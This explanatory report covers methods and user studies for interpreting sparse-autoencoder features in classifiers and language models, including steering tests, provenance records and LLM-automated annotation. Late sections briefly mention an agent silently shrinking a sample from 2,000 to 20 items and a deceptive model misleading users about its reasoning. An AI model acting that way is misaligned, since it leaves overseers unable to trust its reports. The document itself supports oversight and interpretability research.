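Reading ten panels of six passages each takes about five minutes at five seconds per passage, and twenty panels would take ten. With ten panels, a viewer who guesses has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the real one, so the analyst should require four correct picks out of five. If the colleagues choose independently, the chance of this happening by luck is about 0.0005. If they all judge by exactly the same standard, it is about 0.048, still below 5 percent, because each colleague sees new decoys. If everyone saw the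 same nine decoys, colleagues who judge by the same standard would all pick the real panel by luck one time in ten.

If the analyst had chosen this feature because its theme was clear, the software would have to choose the decoys the same way, for instance by taking those with the highest label scores. A feature that fails the lineup may still matter, because a classifier can rely on a single word.

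She can use the written descriptions to check her label. If four colleagues pick the real panel but three of them write "crime", they have distinguished the feature's pattern from chance, but most of their descriptions don't support her label.

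## Testing an explanation the analyst already favours

The analyst now favours the explanation that the classifier files Business stories under Sci/Tech because they are about technology companies. She has read dozens of feature pages with this idea in mind and could easily spend another week finding pages that support it.

Psychologists call this confirmation bias, a term that covers several habits. The main ones, according to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, are considering no alternatives, looking only for supporting evidence, basing a conclusion on that evidence, and staying almost as confident after someone discredits it.

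### How a favored explanation survives

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is the classic demonstration of how people test an explanation they already favour. Participants had to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed, and could test their guesses by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many participants guessed that the numbers had to rise by two. They proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, were told that these obeyed the rule, and announced their guess as the answer.

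The test box in a feature browser makes the same mistake easy. The analyst types five sentences about technology companies, and the "Google" feature is active on all five. Such tests can show that her description is too broad, for instance if the feature is inactive on a sentence about Samsung, but they can't show that it is too narrow. If the feature responds to every large company, it will still be active on all five sentences, and she will find out only by trying a large company outside technology, such as a supermarket chain.

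She can always dismiss a misfit by calling the feature polysemantic, but she probably won't examine the examples that do fit as critically.

An analyst may also stop looking too soon. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book of articles first written for use inside the CIA, describes analysts who pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the information supports it, and look no further if it does. They overlook how much of that information also supports other answers.

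### Prior knowledge is not bias

Someone who has studied a classifier for a month should not give up a well-supported explanation because of one odd snippet. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which she should change her mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if her explanation is true / chance of it if the rival is true)

Suppose she starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of technology companies over a single rival, a probability of 80 percent. She then finds a passage that is three times as likely under the rival. The odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57 percent, so she should still favor technology companies but be much less sure. A second, independent passage of the same kind lowers the odds to 4 to 9, or 31 percent, and she should now prefer the rival.

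Twenty passages that are equally likely under both explanations do not change the odds, so it would be a mistake for the analyst to count them as support. It would also be a mistake to stay at 80 percent after the two misfits. She may reasonably doubt a misfit, as long as she applies the same standard to every passage. If she discards one because it is a near-duplicate, she also has to discard the near-duplicates that support her explanation.

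### A matrix of rival explanations

Heuer's remedy is a procedure called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently, and puts them across the top of a matrix. She lists the evidence down the side, including anything she would expect to see but doesn't. She works along each row, asking whether that item fits each explanation, and removes the items that fit all of them equally. The explanation that conflicts with the fewest items ranks first. She then checks how far the ranking depends on a few items, reports on all the explanations, and notes what future evidence would change the result.

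A row is diagnostic if it helps to distinguish between the explanations. Heuer compares a row that isn't diagnostic to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues tested what activated this feature and also steered it. They gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature turned down, it used words such as "casket".

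| Evidence | Coffee | The letters "coff" | Two concepts, coffee and burials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "coffee shop" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Active on "coffin" | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Turned down, the model writes "casket" for "coffin" | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |

Feature pages are full of examples like the one in the first row, which doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. The second row rules out the label but not the idea that the feature is polysemantic. The third counts against that idea too, because turning down a feature for burials should have made "casket" less likely as well. An analyst could test the ranking further with "espresso", "casket" and "coffers", since each explanation predicts a different pattern of activity on those words.

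### Does the matrix help?

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach the procedure, but controlled trials of it have been discouraging. In the most direct trial, Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use the procedure after a half-day of training or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him.

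| | Used the procedure | Own method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Final conclusion matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |

The last figure for the untrained group covers only the 16 people whose working was clear enough to check. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so neither group did well.

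On the 12 facts alone, the most likely tribe was the Acanda, at about 36 percent. But the Acanda made up only 5 percent of the population. Once the population shares are included, their probability falls to 8 percent, and the correct answer is the Conda, at 46 percent. The procedure has no step for including these prior probabilities. An analyst who uses it to interpret a feature could likewise settle on a rare concept because it fits her snippets slightly better than a common one does.

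*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. Their average error was 0.26 with the procedure and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have had an average error of 0.33. Trained analysts' ratings of how useful each fact was had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the others, but those who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribes.

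The scoring rule may be part of the reason. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one explanation has four items strongly for it and one strongly against, while another has one item weakly for it and one weakly against. The second explanation ranks higher because the procedure scores only the evidence against each explanation. Only 20 percent of the trained analysts followed this rule. Most weighed the evidence on both sides, which is the better method.

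The procedure also failed to help when the evidence was more realistic. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people six criminal cases with informants of varying reliability and phrases such as "likely" in place of numbers. Those who used the procedure were no more consistent in their judgments than a control group. They also tended to score evidence as favoring one side when it favored neither. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. Analysts may make the same mistake with near-duplicate snippets on a feature page.

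Some older trials had more favourable results. One with 24 participants found less confirmation bias among people with no analysis experience, but no improvement among experienced analysts. In another, with nine groups of three students, the bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Both trials were too small to support firm conclusions, though the second is a reason to show a favoured explanation to a colleague who doubts it.

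*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, criticizes Heuer's approach on different grounds, arguing that it supplies mental tricks but no standards for when a conclusion is justified.

Considering rival explanations may still be useful. Participants in the tribe task were given all four possibilities at the start, so the task couldn't test whether the procedure helps people think of one they had missed. That is the harder problem with features, because nobody supplies the list. An analyst could still list rival explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes between them, but estimate how likely each piece of evidence is under each explanation instead of counting conflicts.

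Statistical corrections improved the judgments about the tribes more than the procedure did. On average, the probabilities people gave for the four tribes added up to well over 100 percent. Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 100 percent cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging all 50 people's figures reduced it to 0.09. Much of this improvement is automatic, since the same corrections also reduce the error of random numbers. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers. The first two or three people accounted for most of the reduction in error. Two colleagues who separately write down probabilities for three possible meanings of a feature and average them may therefore gain more than one who carefully fills in a matrix.

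### Stating a belief before seeing the data

In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler remedy on 80 people recruited online. Each answered 16 questions, such as how a programmer's income relates to free time. Half first set the slope of a line on an empty chart to show what they expected, and used a slider to show how unsure they were. Everyone then saw a scatterplot and described in words what they thought the true relationship was. Most plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 were misleading because their slope was far from the true one.

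People who had drawn their expectation were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for the others. Of the relationships they reported, 47.2 percent still didn't exist, compared with 53.5 percent for the others. The paper's headline figures, 21 percent more correct inferences and 12 percent fewer false discoveries, are relative changes, which make gains of about 10 and 6 percentage points look larger. Drawing added almost no time, since both groups took about 53 minutes.

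Koonchanok and colleagues expected the benefit to be largest on misleading plots, where prior knowledge should protect people most, but found no evidence of this. They suggest that drawing an expectation may simply make people think harder about the data.

A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether visual aids could increase the benefit. Everyone first drew what they expected to see. One group then saw the plot with strongly contradicting points in red, another saw it with a shaded band where new points would probably fall, and a third saw the plain plot. The three groups did about equally well. An analyst who has already committed to an explanation may therefore need more than a browser that highlights data contradicting it.

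The design also favored prior beliefs. Koonchanok and colleagues had asked 40 other people about the same topics and set the true relationships to match the average answer, so relying on common sense brought participants closer to the truth. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the belief is wrong. Even so, people who had drawn an expectation were less willing to trust the largest samples, which were the most reliable. One of them dismissed a large sample as "wrong in some sense" because it disagreed with their expectation.

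An analyst who already favours an explanation risks anchoring on her own idea, much as she might anchor on a feature's label if she read it first. People have fairly good common sense about films or incomes, but little about the inside of a news classifier. She could reduce the risk by writing down what each rival explanation predicts, as well as her favourite, and what result would make her abandon the favourite. She might also write predictions only when she has something to test, because in earlier work by the same group, analysts who stated hypotheses first looked at fewer charts and reported fewer observations.

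### Detecting bias from the log

Software could watch for one-sided searching. In *Warning, Bias May Occur* (2017), Wall, Blaha and colleagues proposed several measures that a program can calculate from a log of clicks. One of them, coverage, compares the number of different items a user has opened with the number expected from random clicking. For k clicks among N items,

expected number = N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ)

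bias = 1 − (items opened / expected number)

with any negative result set to zero. If the analyst clicks 100 times within her list of 200 features, random clicking would reach about 79 of them. If she has opened only 30, her score is 0.62. Other measures check whether the opened items resemble the whole list, for instance in how many concern companies.

A high score means her attention was uneven, which may be sensible. She might have returned to the same 30 features because the other 170 were active on punctuation. The log doesn't record what she believes, so a low score doesn't prove she was open-minded either.

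Showing people their own history seems to make them more aware of it but affects their decisions less. The tool Lumos marks the items a user has already examined and compares them with the full data. Its 24 test users became more aware of their habits, and its designers say this may have influenced what they did next. *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021), by Wall, Narechania and colleagues, tested similar displays on people choosing a committee of ten fictitious politicians. Evidence that the displays increased awareness was mixed and came mainly from summaries shown after the choice. The results on biased decisions were inconclusive. In a feature browser, such a display would probably work best as a to-do list of rival features that the analyst hasn't opened.

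### From a pattern to a cause

Her explanation makes a causal claim that nothing on a feature page justifies. People readily infer causes from associations. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues showed people associations such as one between eating breakfast and school grades. Participants correctly agreed that the two were correlated, but many also agreed that one caused the other. Agreement with the causal reading was highest for bar charts and written descriptions and lower for scatterplots. In later experiments, charts that aggregated the data into a few groups tended to look more causal.

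A ranking by error rate reduces all the articles that activate a feature to one percentage. A scatter plot with a dot for each article, showing the feature's activation against the classifier's score for Sci/Tech, might make the analyst more cautious. It would also show her the articles that activate the feature strongly but cause no error.

Kale, Wu and Hullman, in *Causal Support* (2021), compared people's causal judgments with a statistical model's calculation of how strongly the data support each possible explanation. In the first experiment, participants looked for the effect of a treatment. In the second, they looked for a third factor that explained the effect away. They gave too little weight to sample size. Filtering the charts interactively could help, but on average people did no better with common charts than with a table of counts. If an analyst wants to know whether short articles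 explain the errors, a plain table that splits the errors by length may work as well as an elaborate display.

### What steering and patching add

An analyst can break a correlation by intervening on the model, but not by reading more stories. In ordinary news, the "Google" feature is active on stories that also mention gadgets, share prices and lawsuits. If she removes only that feature's contribution and leaves the text unchanged, any change in the predicted category must come from the removal. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, can do the same. It is most informative when the texts in the two runs differ in only one respect, because the copied activation carries every difference between them.

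Ronge and colleagues confirmed that steering often works. With a different coffee feature turned up, the model's favorite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. Other results were odd:

- The baseline model said its favorite sport was baseball. Turning up a tennis feature by a factor of 1 produced soccer, and a factor of 2 produced tennis.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a factor of 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to suffer.
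- A feature labeled as pigeons and airborne topics made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird, at every strength they tried.

Someone who tried only tennis at a setting of 2 would have reported a success. But Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and showed only one continuation for each setting, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be ordinary variation in the model's output. They conclude that safety research should put reliable prediction and control of a model's output ahead of interpreting its features. That priority doesn't help an analyst who wants to know why a classifier made an error, but she also needs repeated trials and a control.

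#### A stronger steering result

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied Gemma 2 2B using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. For a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they measured the features' responses to four or five related prompts and grouped the features by what they responded to, giving groups such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. Their control was a random set with the same number of features at each layer, taken from outside all the labeled groups. They searched for the best intervention strength for both the labeled groups and the random sets.

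| Question | Labeled groups changed the answer as intended | Random sets did |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This is much better evidence than a few striking continuations. The features' large influence in the attribution graph didn't explain the result either. In a comparison with Dallas as the target, amplifying features chosen only for their influence succeeded for at most 6 of 49 states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups and 38 for groups made by people.

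In three of the four areas, the random control sets reduced the probability of the original answer more than the labeled groups did. A researcher who turned off the "Texas" features and measured only whether "Austin" became less likely could have got the same result by turning off features unrelated to Texas, so the informative result was which specific answer replaced "Austin".

A success still shows less than it appears to, because Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair, and some of these directly amplified features for the answer itself. Making the model output "Austin" by amplifying the "Say (Austin)" features doesn't show that it normally reaches that answer through Texas. Combining all three kinds of group worked best for only 15 percent of the state pairs, and the strengths that worked clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, with failures outside those ranges.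 All four areas consist of two-step factual questions put to one model.

#### What one success leaves open

When an analyst removes a feature to test whether it matters, other parts of the model may do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer partly made up for it. A feature can therefore matter even if removing it changes little.

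An intervention can also change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can do this by activating a dormant pathway, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that some good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and attributed the paper's examples to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Either way, the analyst can lower the risk by keeping her changes within the range that occurs in real text, since pushing a feature to 20 times its usual level puts the model in a state that no news story would produce.

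The analyst also has to vary the prompts, since an effect on stories about Google may not appear on stories about Nokia. She should check unrelated text for side effects too. If the same change moves football reports into Sci/Tech, the feature may push all text toward that category, which is a different explanation from hers.

### One explanation tested from start to finish

The analyst now claims that the "Google" feature responds to technology companies and that it causes some of the misfiled stories. The figures below are invented.

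Before running any tests, the analyst writes down what she expects. When she removes the feature from 200 new Business stories about technology companies that the classifier misfiled, at least 50 should return to Business. When she adds it at its usual strength to 200 correctly filed stories about banks, at least 20 should move to Sci/Tech. She also writes that she will drop the explanation if fewer than 20 stories return to Business in the first test.

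The analyst already has three alternatives to her favoured explanation of what the feature responds to. For each of the four explanations, she finds stories that fit only that one.

| New stories | Technology company | American company | Legal dispute | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung opens an office | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Walmart hires seasonal staff | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
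| A patient sues a French hospital | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A Spanish bank's shares fall | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

She collects 50 stories of each kind. The feature is active on 41 of the first kind and on at most 4 of any other kind, so the first part of her claim passes this test.

**Counterexample.** She then looks for stories that activate the feature strongly but that the model still categorises correctly. She finds many, and most report quarterly earnings. The feature can't be enough to cause an error by itself, so she adds a fifth possibility, that it matters only when features for financial events are weak.

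The intervention test compares removing the feature with removing a matched random one. On each of the 200 misfiled stories, the software subtracts the feature's activation times its direction and leaves everything else in place, including the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. For the control, it instead removes a randomly chosen feature that isn't about companies and is active on the same story at about the same strength. It repeats the control 99 times with new picks. Removing an inactive feature would change nothing, so drawing controls from the whole dictionary would have made the test too easy to pass.

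She counts only the stories that return to Business, because a story that leaves Sci/Tech could move to another wrong category. Sixty return when she removes the "Google" feature, compared with at most 14 in any control run. So the feature matters more on these stories than a typical active feature does, although 140 stories stay misfiled.

The second prediction fails. Adding the feature to the bank stories moves only 6 of them to Sci/Tech, and doubling its strength moves 9. When she removes the feature from 200 genuine Sci/Tech stories about technology companies, the classifier labels 45 of them Business.

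In her notes she replaces "the classifier goes by company" with a narrower entry: "The feature contributes to about three in ten of these errors. Adding it to a bank story rarely causes an error. Without it, the classifier also misfiles many real Sci/Tech stories." The idea about weak financial features came from these same stories, so she lists it as untested and sets aside a new sample to test it on.

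## Recording the analysis and delegating parts of it to AI

The analyst's notes now contain a narrow claim about the "Google" feature and the results of two tests. They leave out how she came to that feature, which others she dropped, and how many rankings she tried first. A colleague who wants to check the claim needs this history, which visual analytics researchers call provenance.

### What a record can hold

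Ragan, Endert and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*, reviewed 50 papers and distinguished five types of provenance.

| Type | Example in a feature browser | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model, the SAE, the text sample and its filters | Software |
| Visualization | The rankings, maps and pages on the screen | Software |
| Interaction | Searches, clicks and steering runs | Software |
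| Insight | "Responds to technology companies" | The analyst |
| Rationale | Why she set a feature aside as polysemantic | The analyst |

They also list six uses: remembering one's own work, replicating it, undoing steps, working with colleagues, presenting results, and studying the process of analysis itself. Counting comparisons is an example of the last. A log can record how many features each ranking scored and how many pages the analyst opened, which she needs for statistical corrections. It misses comparisons she makes by eye, which Zgraggen and colleagues could count only by replaying each session with the student.

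### Memory and logs

People often can't fully recall the steps of an analysis they have just finished. In *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process*, Lipford, Stukes and colleagues had ten financial analysts spend 20 minutes looking for suspicious bank transfers, then asked how they had found them. Most could describe the strategy they started with. But of 27 accounts of the exact steps, only one was fully correct, 21 were incomplete and five were wrong. The analysts also tended to leave out dead ends.

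In a second study, participants looked at a timeline of their own actions and volunteered about five reasons each for what they had done. They had hardly ever mentioned reasons without the timeline. The researchers could check about half of these reasons against what the participants had said during the session, and none of those appeared to be wrong.

Someone else can recover part of an analyst's reasoning from a log alone. In *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions*, Dou, Jeong and colleagues gave the logs of ten financial analysts to four students who knew the software but had no training in fraud. The students identified 79 percent of the analysts' findings, 60 percent of their strategies and 60 percent of the methods used to carry out those strategies. The figure for findings is less impressive than it looks, because students only had to notice that an analyst had reached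 a decision, not what it was, and they looked for gaps in the timeline where analysts had stopped to write. The students also reported some findings, strategies and methods that did not exist.

The students did badly at working out the methods of two analysts who had followed spikes in a chart, because the log didn't show the chart. A feature browser would have this problem all the time. Its log might show that the analyst spent 40 seconds on a page, but not which snippets convinced her. The browser should save what was on the page and ask for a short reason only when she keeps, rejects or relabels a feature, since asking more often would interrupt the analysis.

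### A minimum record for one feature

The record for a single claim can be short. For the "Google" feature, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Versions of both, the layer and the feature's number |
| Text | The browser's sample, and the new stories used in tests |
| Query | Predicted Sci/Tech, true Business; 6,144 features scored; any other rankings tried |
| Features opened | 200, of which she kept 40, with a reason for rejecting each of the others |
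| Label | The first version and every revision |
| Tests | Each prediction with its date, all results and the controls |

The SAE's version matters because feature 983 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 983 in another. The last row must include the failed prediction about bank stories, since a reader who saw only the 60 corrected errors would think the explanation is stronger than it is.

A full history can also narrow what the next person looks at. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies*, Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022) asked 36 students to continue another analyst's investigation of 103 documents. All of them got the first analyst's notes, which were only partly correct. One group also saw which parts of the data the analyst had covered, and another saw a history of the analyst's searches and highlights. Students with the history mostly read documents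 the analyst had already read, while more than half of the documents opened by students with only the notes were ones the analyst had not read.

Block and colleagues found no systematic difference in the written conclusions, but they could have missed one because each group had 12 inexperienced students and the reports were very uneven. A colleague checking the "Google" claim independently should probably form a view before opening the history.

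### Grouping features with a language model

Language models now do some of the analyst's work as well as record it. One such job is annotating attribution graphs, the diagrams of which features influenced an answer. A researcher has to sort the features into named groups, such as "Texas", which can take one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this with GPT-5 mini:

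1. The model reads five activating examples of each feature, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a description.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
3. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, or leaves them out.
4. It merges groups that mean the same thing and removes irrelevant ones.

A graph with about 585 features costs around 60 cents. Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. For scoring, a language model read a description of each group and tried to recognize what belonged to it. They didn't score how often software and people grouped the same features together.

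| Groups made by | Found the one member among 10 features | Identified passages that activate the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Software, using the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favors the software because it uses the same kind of written descriptions that the software used to form its groups. People may group features for reasons that such descriptions omit, such as their position in the graph. On the second test, which uses actual text, the software and people did equally well.

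Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The software found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the answer more likely. The increase is more informative than the decrease, because Birardi and Paulo found that changing random sets of features often made the original answer less likely too. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

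When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs and had GPT-5.4 rate them. They then read ten and found two interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. They suggest the model was planning ahead to a river's name. The model may instead have been representing what highways tend to follow, and only an intervention could distinguish these explanations. They present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which is the right use for it.

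### Grouping features by their behavior

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, uses a language model only to write the related prompts, or probes. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on its responses. For example, one feature was labeled "Say (capital)", meaning that it promotes the word "capital", because across the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time before that word. In a single prompt about a state capital, it had peaked on "is" and looked like a feature for the verb. A researcher can trace every decision to a numerical threshold, but Birardi and Paulo did not measure how much the results depend on the thresholds they chose.

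Automatic groups produced 40 successful swaps out of 49 and human groups 38, but this near tie is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The only human-annotated graph was for Dallas, so the human groups supplied only the features that pushed the model toward Austin. The automatic method supplied the features for the other state in every swap. The person had grouped 21 features and the software 458, so two very different selections produced similar results.

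The groups easily beat the matched random controls, but their 72.8 percent success rate for state capitals depends on picking the best of seven combinations for each pair of states. The best single combination at the standard strength worked for 43.6 percent of pairs, which is a better guide for a researcher who has to choose one in advance.

Interventions can also expose bad labels. Birardi and Paulo amplified a group labeled as the company Oculus to make the model name the company's founder, but the model wrote "Rift", the company's product. They concluded that the group represented the product, though they based this explanation on one case and arrived at it after seeing the result.

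### Which errors automation removes

Software applies the same procedure to the five-hundredth feature as to the first and can keep a complete record. It also makes regrouping quick, so the analyst can adopt a better set of categories without spending ten hours rereading.

Other errors remain, and automation repeats them on every feature. The label "lawsuits against technology companies" fit 95 percent of one feature's top examples but only 45 percent of all the passages that activated it. If a language model reads five top examples, the chance that all five fit the label is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. With five passages drawn from all those that activated the feature, the chance is 0.45⁵, or about 2 percent. A model that reads only top examples will therefore tend to make its labels too narrow, and labeling more features won't average this out. Patel and colleagues got similar scores with different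 judging models, but a second model can't detect an error caused by the choice of examples if it is given similar ones.

Probe prompting avoids relying on top examples, but its weakness is that all its probes are variations on the original prompt. They resemble the number sets that Wason's participants proposed to fit their guesses. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near misses, which differ from the prompt in one respect that the model might confuse.

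### Reviewing an analysis that an agent has finished

An AI agent can do a whole analysis, from choosing features to writing the report. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for runs lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, and noticed only because an expert found the result suspicious.

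Reviewing such a run differs from exploring the data because the reviewer starts with the agent's question, categories and conclusion, and has to discover what is missing. Someone who explores the data sees which examples don't fit, changes the categories in response, and knows at least roughly how many ideas failed. The students in Kang and Stasko's study found that the hard part was framing the question and deciding what to collect, and an agent may do both before the reviewer sees the work. Logs also help a reviewer less than they help the person who did the analysis. In Lipford and colleagues' study, a timeline helped analysts remember their own reasons, but a reviewer has no memory of the agent's work.

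Suh and colleagues divide an agent's run into three levels: the goal, the agent's decisions, and the artifacts it produced, such as hypotheses and experiments. In their tool, Atlas, a tree starts from the goal and shows the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its recorded reasons. The user can view the artifacts as a table, a timeline, clusters or a graph, among other forms, and trace each artifact back to a decision.

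Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with a chat window and a document viewer. The runs had produced an average of 170 artifacts each. Participants' median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and their median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. The ordinary log contained the same rejected directions, but participants had trouble finding them.

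These are participants' ratings of their own understanding, and Suh and colleagues did not report whether participants caught more of the agent's mistakes. A tidy tree could also make a poor decision look well considered. In the earlier interviews, one researcher reported following the agent's top recommendation 80 percent of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. Whether that was too often depends on how good the recommendations were.

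### Accepting a wrong suggestion

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that analysts often relied on brief sanity checks of the data to verify an AI's work. These checks can catch an impossible total but would miss a plausible label for the wrong concept. *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023) points out that data analysis often has several reasonable paths and no single correct answer, which makes an assistant's explanations harder to judge.

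*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advice in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these matched their own initial errors. Similarly, an analyst who already believes that the classifier goes by company may accept a wrong label about companies more readily than a wrong label about football.

Assistants may also narrow the search. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) reports that participants asked focused questions and suggests that they may have explored less of the data as a result, but the study had no comparison group without an assistant.

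Organizations could measure over-reliance directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes inserting deliberate mistakes into an assistant's output and seeing whether the user notices. In a feature browser, an organization could swap the labels of a few features, count how many swaps an analyst catches, and correct the labels before she uses them in a conclusion.

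### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also help people study how it works. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversation in which the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model. It might volunteer a clarification or suggest something to explore. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals. The approach could work for a chat model, but not for the news classifier, which can't hold a conversation.

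A model may explain itself wrongly. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the user, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work. They propose questioning a model while changing its internal activations, so that a false account would have to stay consistent with the evidence from each intervention. They report no experiment on whether this exposes deception.

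Their reply also doesn't solve the problem of honest mistakes. A cooperative model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that doesn't match its computation. Adapting to the user adds another risk, because users are least likely to question explanations that fit what they already believe. Evaluation is also difficult, because each user's replies change the conversation and therefore the explanation.

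An analyst can treat a model's account of its own reasoning as a hypothesis to test. If the model attributes its answer "Austin" to an intermediate step about Texas, she can ask it to predict its answer when the "Texas" features are replaced with those for California, then make the replacement to check. She should ask an unrelated model for the same prediction. If that model also predicts "Sacramento", the first model's correct prediction is no evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

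## What user studies of interpretability tools have found

Most evidence on analysts' mistakes comes from people working with charts, documents and numbers. Far fewer researchers have studied people using interpretability tools. Most of these researchers recorded whether participants liked a tool, but few checked whether participants' conclusions were right. Nobody seems to have published a user study of Neuronpedia or of the tools that draw attribution graphs.

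The larger studies also provide little evidence about experts. Those described here with 60 or more participants recruited members of the public online, and no test of an expert tool had more than 12 participants. Yet *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces to the internals of AI models, only three of which are for people without technical training.

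### Feature browsers

Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who already knew how researchers use SAEs. Each student spent two hours on a video call. They took a tutorial, answered practice questions that checked that they could read the displays, spent half an hour with the news classifier, and then gave an interview.

The students found the error rankings helpful and mostly clear, though they didn't find it obvious how to rank features by overall error rate. Most wanted a list of all the features active on a given text. Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them, and others asked for groups of features that are often active together.

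Some students also had trouble reproducing a feature's behavior with their own test sentences. One called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure" but thought the quality of the SAEs would hold it back, and Kerrigan and colleagues listed ways to train better ones. Better SAEs may be the right remedy, but a student could have the same trouble with a good feature after misreading it or pasting in a snippet without the necessary context. The pilot had no features with a known meaning, so its results can't show which of these causes was responsible.

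Five people are enough to find a tool's worst problems. If a problem affects a third of users, the chance that at least one of five people runs into it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent. But five people are too few to measure how often users reach a wrong conclusion. Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to know how usable the tool was and did not try to measure wrong conclusions.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models, and three had experience in explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each student spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept they chose. They then rated ten statements about the tool from 1 to 5.

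Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for wanting to use the tool again. Of the 120 individual ratings, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and four were neutral. Because nobody disagreed with any statement, the ratings can't show which of the six views needs work. They also can't show whether ConceptViz is better than an ordinary feature page, because the students had nothing to compare it with.

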